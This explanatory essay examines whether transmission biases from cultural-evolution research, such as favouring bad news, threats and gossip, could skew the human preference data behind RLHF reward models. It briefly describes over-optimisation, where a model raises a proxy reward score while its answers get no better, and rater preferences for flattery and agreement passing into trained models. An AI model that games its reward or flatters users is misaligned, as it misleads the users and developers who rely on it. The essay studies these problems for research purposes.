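# How evolved transmission biases distort human feedback used to train AI

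## What is a transmission bias, and how does human feedback become a reward?

A transmission bias is a systematic tendency to adopt or pass on some cultural items, such as stories, beliefs or techniques, more readily than others. The term comes from the study of cultural evolution, where researchers ask why some of the things people learn from each other spread and last while others die out. Two examples are the tendencies to retell bad news and to copy people of high standing.

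Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A tendency that regularly sways people's choices can therefore affect the scores, and through them the chatbot's behaviour. Few studies have tested directly whether this happens with the tendencies known from cultural evolution.

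### How cultural items spread

Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *Experimental and theoretical models of human cultural evolution*, define culture as information that people learn from one another (social learning) rather than inherit genetically or work out alone. Cultural items vary, they are copied from person to person, and they compete to be remembered and used. For instance, English speakers have replaced many irregular verbs with regular ones since medieval times. Researchers who describe culture as Darwinian mean only that it has these properties, not that it changes by the same mechanisms as genes or that whatever spreads is good for the people who adopt it.

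For an item to spread, someone must notice it and take an interest, then remember it, then decide to tell somebody else. The psychologists Eriksson and Coultas named these phases choose-to-receive, encode-and-retrieve and choose-to-transmit, and Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, sorted the experimental evidence by phase. Some biases mainly affect attention and memory, while others mainly affect the decision to share.

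Stubbersfield also separates content biases from context biases. A content bias is a preference for an item because of what it says or does. Some content biases favor useful items, as when people copy the technique that brings the bigger payoff. Others, such as preferences for emotional, threatening, social or stereotype-consistent material, have no obvious connection with payoff.

A context bias depends on the circumstances of copying, such as who holds the item or how many people do. Under prestige bias, people prefer to learn from those with high social position, reputation or knowledge. Conformity has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. A conformist adopts the most common variant with a probability greater than its share of the population. If 60 per cent of villagers bake bread one way, a newcomer who copies a villager at random will bake that way with probability 0.6, while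 a conformist newcomer will do so with a higher probability, say 0.8.

"Bias" is a statistical term here. Kempe and Mesoudi use it for any departure from random copying and distinguish it from the sense in "racial bias". Someone who learns archery from the best archer in the district is biased in this sense, but the choice is sensible. A transmission bias is a source of error only relative to some purpose, and telling a story to a friend has a different purpose from judging which of two answers would help a stranger.

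Kempe and Mesoudi count both innate and learned rules as biases, so a tendency can be called a bias whatever its origin. Several biases have evolutionary explanations. One is that people attend quickly to threats because detecting danger early helped their ancestors survive. An experiment in which people remember threats better is evidence of a difference in memory, but showing that natural selection produced the difference takes other evidence, for example from different cultures or from infants.

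### The transmission chain

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the standard laboratory method, the transmission chain, which works like the telephone game. One participant reads a short text and then writes it down from memory. A second participant reads only that version and writes it down in turn, and so on. The researcher then compares each version with the starting text, typically by counting how many of its statements survive. Researchers run several chains in parallel so that one forgetful participant does not determine the result.

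In one of Bartlett's experiments, British participants passed along an American Indian story, "The War of the Ghosts". They left out the warriors' names. In the original, something black comes out of a dying man's mouth, and the participants turned this into his soul leaving his body. Their changes made the story closer to what they already expected a story to contain.

Experimenters test for a content bias by starting the chain with two kinds of material, matched as closely as possible in length and difficulty, and seeing which lasts longer. Repeated retelling makes small differences easier to see. Suppose that each retelling preserves 90 per cent of the social details in a text and 80 per cent of the rest. The gap grows from 10 percentage points after one retelling to about 25 after four, when about 66 per cent of the social details remain and 41 per cent of the others.

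One mathematical account treats each participant as a Bayesian learner who combines the version received from the previous person with prior expectations and passes on the result. The same expectations apply at every step, so their influence on the material accumulates. Kempe and Mesoudi report that such models have reproduced the qualitative results of experiments designed without the models in mind.

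A chain of this kind therefore measures survival in memory. Stubbersfield points out that its participants choose neither what they receive nor what they transmit, because they read what the experimenter gives them and reproduce as much as they can. This leaves out two of the three phases. Some researchers have addressed this by asking people which headline they would like to read. Others use an "open diffusion" design, in which they give an item to a few members of a group and watch who tells whom. This is closer to ordinary life but allows less experimental control.

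### From one comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF to a combination of ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. The textbook's online edition, the RLHF Book, describes the three-stage recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They first train it further on example questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. The next stage uses comparisons.

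The RLHF Book contrasts two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Suppose a rater, someone the developer or a contractor pays to judge answers, sees both and picks the warmer one. The training record now holds the prompt, the two replies and the choice.

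The reward model receives very little else. In its early work, Anthropic asked raters to mark their preference on an eight-point scale but still reduced it to a binary signal for training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer is only the one the rater found better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends on the difference between their scores:

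P(a preferred to b) = logistic(β(r(a) − r(b))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The rationality parameter, β, expresses how closely choices follow the scores. At β = 0, raters choose at random regardless of the scores, and as β grows, they pick the higher-scoring answer almost every time. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. With β set to 1, a lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The course site ApXML omits β from the formula, as most engineers do, which amounts to setting it to 1. This doesn't affect how well the model can fit the data, because doubling β and halving all the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

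The scores also have no natural zero. The *Reward Model Training Demo*, a teaching page from Oakland University, notes that adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change any preference probability. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the previous stage, altered to output a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to minimise −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair, so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The force of each correction is proportional to one minus that probability. If the reward model gives the warm and the blunt reply equal scores, the rater's choice pushes those scores apart with a force of 0.5. Once the model gives that choice a probability of 0.95, another such choice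 pushes with a force of only 0.05.

Over many comparisons, the reward model learns to give high scores to features that chosen responses tend to have. In Oakland's small demonstration, a program generates artificial choices from a hidden rule that gives more weight to correctness and safety than to length. It then fits a weight to each feature of the responses, using only the choices and not the rule. In real training, the choices come from people, whose reasons for preferring an answer aren't recorded.

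The formula assumes that human preferences are more orderly than they are. Lecture 8 lists how they depart from the axioms that would justify a single score: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), and have several dimensions, which the model reduces to one number.

In the last stage, the language model generates several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeated many times, this process is a powerful search for whatever raises the score. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, it can keep rising while the answers get no better or even get worse, a problem known as over-optimisation. Developers commonly limit this with a penalty that grows as the model's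 outputs differ more from those it gave before this stage.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons in one step. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the probability the language model gives a response, relative to the probability its starting version gives it.

### Where human comparisons still enter

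RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how the single pipeline of 2022 had been replaced by 2024. Open recipes combined instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while closed recipes used many stages of RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, so they don't require a human rater. In 2025 the recipe for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 centred on large-scale reinforcement learning, and some 2026 recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one.

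Automatic checks cannot settle questions such as how to answer a frightened user. Preferences and written rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for such questions, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader, often another AI model, uses to mark an answer. Some rubrics still depend on human comparisons, because developers have used preference data to train the models that write them.

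AI models also supply many of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written set of principles to produce preference pairs without a human rater. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives cost and speed as reasons for the shift to AI-generated data, and says it became practical only with GPT-4-class models. The publisher Manning, in its summary of the textbook's chapter on the subject, stresses that such data complement human input and do not replace it.

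Companies still use human raters to train the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that workers on data platforms help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. Chatbot users also give feedback when they choose between two answers or press a thumbs-up button, although companies do not always train on it.

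Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. A bias that researchers measure in a public dataset may therefore be weaker, stronger or absent in the data behind a commercial chatbot.

Practitioners know that raters have biases. Lambert mentions that raters give undue weight to an answer's opening words, like flattery and agreement, and prefer longer answers and certain formatting, and he warns that such biases pass easily into the final model. Researchers could use work on cultural evolution to add other candidate biases, such as preferences for threatening details, social information, familiar stereotypes and prestigious sources. They could also identify these candidates before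 anyone had trained a model and noticed something odd in its answers.

That prediction could be wrong for ordinary reasons. Raters can see both answers on the screen, so they don't have to remember either, and they follow instructions that a person retelling a story never receives. Preferring the answer with a warning may also be correct, if the danger is real. It is therefore an empirical question whether the biases that govern what people notice, remember and retell predict errors in the rewards that developers fit to people's ratings.

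## Which content do people pass on in experiments?

The preference for bad news has more experimental support than any other content bias. Psychologists have also tested threats, gossip, stereotypes, disgusting details and supernatural ideas, with less consistent results. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people retell material. Experiments in which people choose what to share or read have produced different results for some kinds of content.

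### Bad news

Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, in *The sky is falling* (2017), passed a story along 92 chains of four people each. Some events in the story were clearly good, some were clearly bad, and others were ambiguous. In an invented example, a character who bursts into tears on opening a letter may have had wonderful or terrible news. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became increasingly negative as the story moved down the chain. Where more of the bad events survived, participants also tended to give the ambiguous ones a negative meaning, so a single general bias may cause both effects.

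The researchers showed participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety. The more anxious participants did not make the story any more negative, although the researchers had expected anxious people to pass on more bad news.

In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the paper, Piers Kelly wondered what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. A fictional story needs a problem to be interesting, so people may keep the bad events because they make a better plot. Thomas Müller pointed out that the experiment did not compare good and bad events with neutral ones. Good events might also have an advantage over neutral ones, though a smaller one than bad events have.

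Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, used factual material. They ran seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. Psychologists call nuclear energy a dread risk, meaning that people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and catastrophic. The first person in each chain read four press articles that gave a balanced account of dangers and advantages, then wrote a message for the next person. Later participants normally saw only the previous message.

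On average, 74 per cent of the positive and negative statements in the nuclear messages were negative, against 65 per cent in the messages about food additives. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but did not change significantly along the food additive chains. The best predictor of a message's negativity was the negativity of the previous message. People who already knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages.

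Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy. They split each chain in two at the sixth position, and in one branch they gave the sixth person the original articles along with the latest message. These people distorted fewer statements than their counterparts in the other branch (20 per cent against 61). Their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain, and were not significantly less negative than those in the other branch. The comparison between branches involved only seven messages on each side, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

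### Threats

Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, tested whether people pass on information about threats more readily than other negative information. For example, the claim that a running shoe damages the ankle describes a threat, while the claim that it is ugly is negative but doesn't warn of any danger.

Participants in the study read short descriptions of products such as hair dye, running shoes and acne medication. According to the American Council on Science and Health, each description had eight sentences: two described a threat, two described some other bad quality and four were neutral. The first 25 people each chose seven sentences to pass on, the next 25 each chose six from those they received, and so on for five rounds. Sentences about threats were passed on more often than the other negative sentences, and much more often than the neutral ones. Participants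 did not have to reproduce the text from memory, so this result mainly reflects what they chose to pass on.

In another version, Blaine and Boyer described the danger as "rare" or gave it a probability of 2 per cent, and participants still passed it on most often. When they added almost certain benefits, with a probability of 95 per cent in some versions, participants again passed on threats most often, with the benefits close behind. Participants also sought out information about threats. When they could ask for more information instead of passing it on, they asked about the unlikely threats 63 per cent of the time, other negative qualities 38 per cent of the time and the likely benefits 34 per cent of the time.

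This preference need not be a mistake. A 2 per cent chance of a serious injury can matter more to a customer than a near-certain improvement in comfort. The experiment shows that people prioritise even unlikely threats, but not that they give them too much weight.

People may also share warnings because it makes them look knowledgeable. In five studies, Boyer and Parren (*Threat-related information suggests competence*, 2015) had participants compare two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a danger. Participants tended to judge the source that mentioned the danger as more competent.

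Another reason may be that people find warnings easier to believe. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compare the human mind to a smoke detector, whose designers accept some false alarms because missing a fire can be fatal. Similarly, ignoring a true warning could have killed an ancestor, while heeding a false one usually wasted only some time and effort. The researchers see no such general imbalance for promises of benefit, because wrongly believing a promise is sometimes worse than wrongly doubting one, and sometimes not.

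To test this idea, the researchers wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, without changing whether the fact was true. For instance, one version could say that 3 per cent of people who take up an activity get hurt, and the other that 97 per cent enjoy it without getting hurt. The researchers told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news media, and asked them to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely each was to be true. No one saw both versions of the same fact.

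Statements about hazards scored 4.74 on average, and statements about benefits scored 4.34. Fessler and colleagues report a standardised effect of d = 0.55, where d is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. Dividing that difference by the standard deviations they give produces a slightly smaller figure, 0.48. The result held when they left out any one statement.

In a follow-up study, the gap was widest among people who saw the world as dangerous. Fessler and colleagues then examined urban legends from the internet and supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world, and found more hazards than benefits in both collections. Their theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if people believed both kinds of story equally and remembered or enjoyed the frightening ones more.

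### Gossip and other social content

According to one theory, human intelligence evolved mainly to deal with the complications of living in groups. If so, people should be especially good at remembering who did what to whom. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), tested this with short paragraphs, most of them about a student called Nancy. In the gossip paragraph, Nancy is pregnant by her married professor, who refuses to see her. Another paragraph describes her studies and career plans, and a third gives facts about Denver. People passed on more of the gossip than of the other two paragraphs, and they did so more accurately.

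The gossip was also the only paragraph with a plot, so for a second experiment the researchers rewrote the material to make one event lead to the next in every paragraph. For example, Nancy oversleeps and misses a lecture, and dry weather leads to forest fires. They also added an everyday social episode, in which Nancy gets lost on the way to a swimming pool and an old man asks a bus driver for directions on her behalf. Ten chains of four people passed on all the paragraphs. People passed on both social paragraphs better than both non-social ones, and the results for the affair and the trip to the pool did not differ significantly.

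Later evidence supports the general advantage of social material more clearly than it supports the finding that scandal adds nothing. A reanalysis of the original data with newer statistical methods, *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, confirms that participants recalled both social paragraphs better than the non-social ones. But it also finds that they recalled the gossip more accurately than the everyday episode.

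A master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), repeated part of the experiment with 40 students and slightly longer versions of the paragraphs. Participants again recalled the gossip well, but 11 of the 40 retellings contained nothing about the trip to the pool. The dissertation also raises a problem with the original comparison. Nancy reaches the pool but misses the lecture, so the social stories had a satisfying ending and the non-social story about her did not. Participants recalled a new version, in which she solves her problem alone, neither significantly better than the one in which she fails nor significantly worse than the gossip. With only ten chains, the experiment could not separate the effect of other people in the story from the effect of a good plot.

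### Stereotypes, disgust and the supernatural

People sometimes remember a surprising detail better because it contradicts a stereotype. In one experiment that Stubbersfield reviews, Kashima (2000) found this advantage early in the chains, but details that fitted the stereotype survived better over the whole chain. Lyons and Kashima (2006) later found that stereotypes gained an advantage only when participants were trying to communicate with someone else. People who want a stranger to understand them may rely on what everyone already expects. But communication may not be the whole explanation. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* used chains to test whether biased memory could be enough, and reports evidence that gender stereotypes re-emerge spontaneously.

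Some of the most promising early results came from studies of disgust. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) gave people more and less disgusting versions of urban legends. People preferred to read the more disgusting versions, remembered them better and were more willing to pass them on. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the work in 2016, they did not find the memory advantage in an Indian sample. American participants still preferred to share disgusting stories, but Indian participants preferred stories that evoked happiness or surprise. This difference between countries makes it hard to treat the preference for sharing disgusting stories as a fixed human tendency.

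Supernatural ideas also spread well in experiments, as long as they are not too strange. Psychologists call an idea minimally counterintuitive if it breaks one or two basic assumptions about how people, animals or objects work. A ghost, for example, thinks like a person but can pass through walls. Barrett and Nyhof (2001) found that people pass on such ideas more faithfully than ordinary or merely bizarre ones (reported in Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008, *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*). Other researchers have found that people in France, Nepal and Gabon remember minimally counterintuitive ideas better. This advantage disappears when a story contains too many such ideas, and some studies suggest that it depends on whether the strange element helps make the story coherent.

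### Good deeds

Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, found that stories of kindness spread better than stories of wrongdoing, the opposite of what a simple negativity bias would predict. They wrote pairs of short stories with the same outcome, which somebody brought about deliberately in only one version. In one pair, a man called Nigel finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre, which was punctured by a thorn in one version and slashed by someone in the other.

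Ten chains of four people retold ten of these stories. Moral versions as a group survived no better than the others. But people retold a story more faithfully the more morally good a separate group of raters had judged it to be. Each extra point on the goodness scale roughly doubled the odds that a statement would survive. Higher moral badness scores had no such effect. In a second study, the researchers also measured the electrical activity of participants' skin, a sign of physiological arousal. Morally good content again survived best, and people retold more arousing material less faithfully.

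This complicates, but doesn't overturn, the idea that bad news always survives better than good news. The first study had only 40 participants and ten stories, and its statistical model had to separate the effect of moral goodness from those of emotion, length and several other features. The study also found that stories evoking anger or disgust survived better than stories evoking gratitude or elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing a good deed. Negative emotions and good deeds may both help a story survive.

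### Retelling compared with sharing

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) tested whether the preferences that appear when people retell a story also appear when they only decide whether to share it, which does not require remembering it. He wrote one short story for each of three biases, in a neutral version and a version with one detail changed. The story for disgust described a disease outbreak in a hospital. The neutral version said that the disease spread by touch, while the disgusting version traced it to contaminated faeces in the toilets.

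In the first experiment, 1,080 people in the UK retold the stories in chains of three, with 60 chains for each version. In the second, another 1,200 people read the same stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends on their favourite social media.

| Detail added to the story | Advantage in retelling | Odds ratio, anonymous sharing | Odds ratio, sharing with friends |
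|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.126 (p < 0.001) | 1.90 (p < 0.001) | 1.83 (p = 0.010) |
| Threatening | 0.098 (p < 0.001) | 1.26 (p = 0.213) | 1.18 (p = 0.428) |
| Disgusting | 0.040 (p = 0.189) | 0.69 (p = 0.046) | 0.94 (p = 0.769) |

The retelling figures are coefficients from Acerbi's statistical model. They appear to be differences in the proportion of the story that survived. If so, people retained about 13 percentage points more of the negative version than of the neutral one. The sharing figures are odds ratios calculated from his coefficients, where 1 means no difference. If 20 per cent of people would share the neutral story, an odds ratio of 1.9 means that about 32 per cent would share the negative one.

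Negative content had an advantage in both tasks, but disgusting content had no advantage in either. People sharing anonymously slightly preferred the neutral version to the disgusting one. Acerbi suggests that both versions of the hospital story may have attracted attention because they involved a risk of infection.

Threatening content had a clear advantage in retelling, but not a statistically significant one in sharing. There could still be an effect on sharing, because the result for anonymous sharing is compatible with an odds ratio from about 0.9 to 1.8, judging by its p-value. The top of that range is close to the effect for negative content.

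Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger when people retell a story than when they share it. He ran each experiment twice and pooled the data. When he analyzed the runs separately, he found the predicted advantage in four of six comparisons for retelling, but in only two of twelve for sharing. Participants only said what they would share, and he tested each bias with only one story.

Acerbi's result for threats seems to conflict with that of Blaine and Boyer, whose participants strongly preferred to pass on threats even though they did not have to remember them. The results may differ because the experiments offered different choices. Blaine and Boyer made people choose between sentences about the same product, so people weighed every threat against something less urgent. Acerbi asked people whether they would share a whole story, and they could decline because it had nothing to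 do with them or their friends. They agreed to share anonymously in only 27 per cent of cases, and with friends in only 18 per cent.

Whether people pass on negative content also depends on the alternative. Acerbi compared negative stories with neutral ones. Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018), in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, compared them with positive ones, and American participants more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. These results are consistent if people prefer negative stories to neutral ones and positive stories to negative ones. Stubbersfield reports that participants favoured positive stories for strangers and negative ones only for friends. People who bring bad news risk making a poor impression, which matters more with strangers.

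The advantage of social content also seems to depend on memory. Stubbersfield and two colleagues found in 2015 that urban legends about relationships survived retelling better than legends about threats to survival. When people chose which legends to read or pass on, the social ones had no advantage. The experiment did not include neutral stories, so both kinds might still have an advantage over them.

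### How dependable and how large the effects are

The negativity bias in retelling is the most dependable of these effects. It has appeared with fictional stories and factual messages, and in both small student samples and large online ones. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, compared several kinds of content within the same stories and found that negative emotional information was among the most likely to be passed on. Information about survival also did well. Positive emotional information had no advantage, and gossip did no better than ordinary social interaction.

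Several research groups have also found that social content has an advantage in retelling, but they used few texts. People remember and believe information about threats more readily, and choose it more often when they must pick between sentences, but the preference was not significant when Acerbi asked people whether they would share a whole story. Stereotypes gain an advantage mainly over several retellings, and perhaps mainly when people are trying to communicate. Disgust has the least reliable effect. Two studies found an advantage for moral goodness, but both came from the same group.

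Even the better-supported effects are moderate. Fessler and colleagues' figures imply that roughly two-thirds of their participants found hazards more believable than benefits on average, while the rest showed the opposite tendency or none. In Blaine and Boyer's experiment, people passed up the chance to learn more about an unlikely threat 37 per cent of the time. Differences accumulate along a transmission chain, so figures from the end of one overstate the bias in a single person's decision.

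Most participants were American or British, and many were students or online workers. Stubbersfield notes that older adults tend to remember positive material better than negative material, the reverse of the usual pattern. The size of a content bias, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on who takes part, what they must do with the text and what other content it competes with.

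## Is rating two answers like passing on a story?

Raters do not retell anything. They read two answers, pick one and go on to the next pair. Predicting their choices from experiments on retelling and sharing takes an argument with four premises:

1. People favour certain content when they pass material on.
2. They favour it partly because of what they notice and value, and not only because of what they remember.
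3. Raters notice and value the same things when they compare two answers.
4. The instructions and working conditions of raters do not remove the effect.

If all four are true, raters will choose answers with the favoured content more often than its usefulness justifies. Retelling experiments give good evidence that people favour negative content, and weaker evidence that they favour other kinds. But raters only select between answers, and according to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, transmission chain studies more often examine how people transform material than how they select it.

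### Biases without memory

A rater has both answers on the screen, so a bias that works by making some details easier to remember should matter little. It may have some effect when the answers are long, because the rater will have forgotten parts of one by the time they finish the other.

Rating partly resembles both of the remaining phases of transmission, choosing what to receive and choosing what to transmit. The rater says which text is better to read, and other people will get answers like the chosen one. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* compares both kinds of choice to sharing on social media, which doesn't require memorising anything either. But people who browse headlines can ignore most of them, while a rater has to read whatever appears.

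Stubbersfield suggests that biases for threats and negative emotion work mainly through attention and memory, while those for stereotypes and positive emotion work mainly through the decision to pass something on. The evidence in his review looks like this:

| Content | Choosing what to receive | Remembering | Choosing what to transmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Draws attention, though age and culture make a difference | Usually an advantage | Depends on the audience and the alternative |
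| Threatening | Draws attention, and people believe it more readily | An advantage | Mixed results |
| Social | Little direct evidence | An advantage | No advantage over threats in the only study |
| Fits a stereotype | No direct tests | Exceptions often do better in one person's memory, stereotypes over a whole chain | An advantage when people are trying to communicate |
| Disgusting | An advantage | Mixed results | An advantage among Americans but not Indians |

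The findings on attention are hard to apply to raters. Many of them come from experiments with pictures and faces, not text. Stubbersfield also points out that people may notice unpleasant things quickly in order to avoid them. A frightening detail could draw a rater's attention to an answer and then make the rater reject it.

Findings conflict on whether people prefer to pass on negative or positive content. Stubbersfield reports an experiment in which people favoured negative content when the receiver was absent but not when the receiver was present. Other participants preferred to tell strangers positive stories. A chatbot's future user is both absent and a stranger, so the two results suggest opposite predictions for raters. *How ‘who someone is’ and ‘what they did’ influences gossiping about them* found that people chose to pass on negative gossip slightly more than positive gossip.

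Acerbi also found the preference for negative content when participants only said what they would share, so memory is clearly not its only cause. In the same experiment, threats no longer had a significant advantage. For social content, almost all the evidence involves memory, so there is little reason to expect the same effect in ratings.

### Two texts side by side

Boyer and Parren ran experiments that resemble rating two answers more closely than any transmission chain does. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw two short descriptions side by side, supposedly written by employees of different businesses. The topics were a trek in the Amazon, the installation of a computer program and a recipe for wildebeest stew.

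The two descriptions gave the same information except for one sentence. For instance, one writer warned of leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Participants then chose the writer they thought was more competent or answered "don't know".

The writer who mentioned a danger received 73 per cent of the choices for the trek, against 22 per cent for the other writer. The split was 69 to 26 per cent for the program and 56 to 41 per cent for the stew. The stew result, 62 people against 45, could be chance. In a second study, Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentences with unattractive but harmless facts, such as the stew's grey colour. The writer who mentioned a danger won clearly on all three topics, so a general preference for bad news does not explain the result.

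In another of their studies, people rated the usefulness of each description from 1 to 7, one after the other. The first description people read scored about the same whether it contained a danger (5.4) or not (5.5). Descriptions with a danger scored higher when people had already read one without. Descriptions without a danger seemed to score lower after one with a danger, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The preference therefore came from comparing the descriptions. Raters in RLHF usually compare answers, so they might favour one with a warning even if they would score both equally when seeing each on its own.

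The preference also depended on the question. When Boyer and Parren asked which writer was more honest, the choices were close to chance overall. When they asked which was more pleasant, participants tended to choose the writer who had not mentioned a danger.

This matters because developers often ask raters which answer is more "helpful". In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that one rater may take this word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Raters who want information may behave like the participants who judged competence, and raters who want support like those who judged pleasantness. The same warning could then raise an answer's rating among some raters and lower it among others.

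These experiments show that people can favour threats in a direct comparison without having to remember anything. They do not show how strong the effect would be in ordinary ratings, because participants judged the writer rather than the text, and the texts differed in only one important sentence. Two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways, so any single detail is less likely to decide the choice.

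### Audience, pay and instructions

People who tell a story often want to impress their audience, whereas raters never meet the user but have an employer who may check their work. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters are typically crowdworkers, and OpenAI selected raters for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate (76 per cent). Raters who know that their employer values agreement have a reason to choose what they think others will choose. This could make personal tastes less influential and familiar expectations, including stereotypes, more so.

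People adapt what they pass on to the situation. *Context congruence* gives the example of someone who repeats friends' opinions among peers but a former teacher's opinions when teaching, although it adds that this still needs empirical testing.

Many experiments on transmission also use paid online workers, so pay does not sharply separate rating answers from passing on a story. Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, paid people $1.30 to choose the more inspirational of two quotations in each of nine pairs, which took about two and a half minutes. The quotations that had won most often in an earlier test without authors' names also tended to win in this one, while a famous author's name had no detectable effect. People may therefore show no preference for prestigious sources in a task even when the content strongly affects their choices.

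Some participants were not paying attention. In one pair, 39 of the 200 participants preferred a meaningless string of words to a real quotation. Boyer and Parren excluded 55 of the 166 people in their first study for finishing too quickly to have read the texts properly. Researchers can remove such people from an experiment, but developers can remove inattentive raters only if their checks catch them.

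In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged strain from stress and fatigue may also change what raters reward. For example, someone who labels violent material in the morning may judge comforting replies differently in the afternoon. They present this as a hypothesis and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

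Written guidelines are probably the biggest difference between the tasks. A rater may have pages of rules that put accuracy before interest, while someone retelling a story has none. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions among the things that change human judgments, along with culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. Guidelines might remove a content bias, but they might also produce the same pattern of ratings without one. If raters must reward safety advice, answers with warnings will win more often even if no rater is especially interested in threats.

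Guidelines also help settle what counts as an error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the designers' judgment, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising their own authority as representatives of the public. A liking for gossip is a mistake if the guidelines require raters to ignore it, and a source of error if their task is to identify the more accurate answer. But if raters represent the public, that liking may be one of the preferences they are there to express.

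### Shortcuts as a rival explanation

Checking an answer takes time, and raters may lack the knowledge to do it, so they may rely on signs of quality that are easy to see. A warning makes an answer seem thorough, as does length or a confident tone. Fessler and colleagues similarly argue that, in conversation, listeners can reasonably assume that someone who stresses a hazard intends to warn them. A rater could therefore favour warnings because they usually indicate a careful answer, without being drawn to threats themselves.

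A developer could test this by making answers easier to check, such as by giving raters more time and a reliable list of the relevant facts. A shortcut should then lose most of its influence, while a real preference for threats should remain. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* points out that people remain overconfident even when they know about the problem and have ample time to do better, which limited mental capacity cannot explain. The test would be imperfect because extra time might also weaken a bias that works by attracting attention.

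It would help to compare a warning with another detail that is equally specific and useful. If raters still chose the warning, thoroughness could not explain the choice. Boyer and Parren's second study came close to this comparison, and people in a preliminary test found all the sentences useful. But the alternative to the leech warning was a sentence about the region's poverty and lack of schools, which probably helps a trekker less.

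The two explanations also predict that different people will favour warnings most. Fessler and colleagues found that people who see the world as dangerous are especially inclined to believe statements about hazards. If the same mechanism affects ratings, these people should favour warnings most, even when checking is easy. If raters are merely saving effort, those who check least should favour warnings most, and they should also favour other signs of quality that have nothing to do with danger.

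Ghafouri and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that raters often have no settled preference and form one from whatever stands out at the time. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 points for harmfulness, but gave 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. The researchers report that such inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

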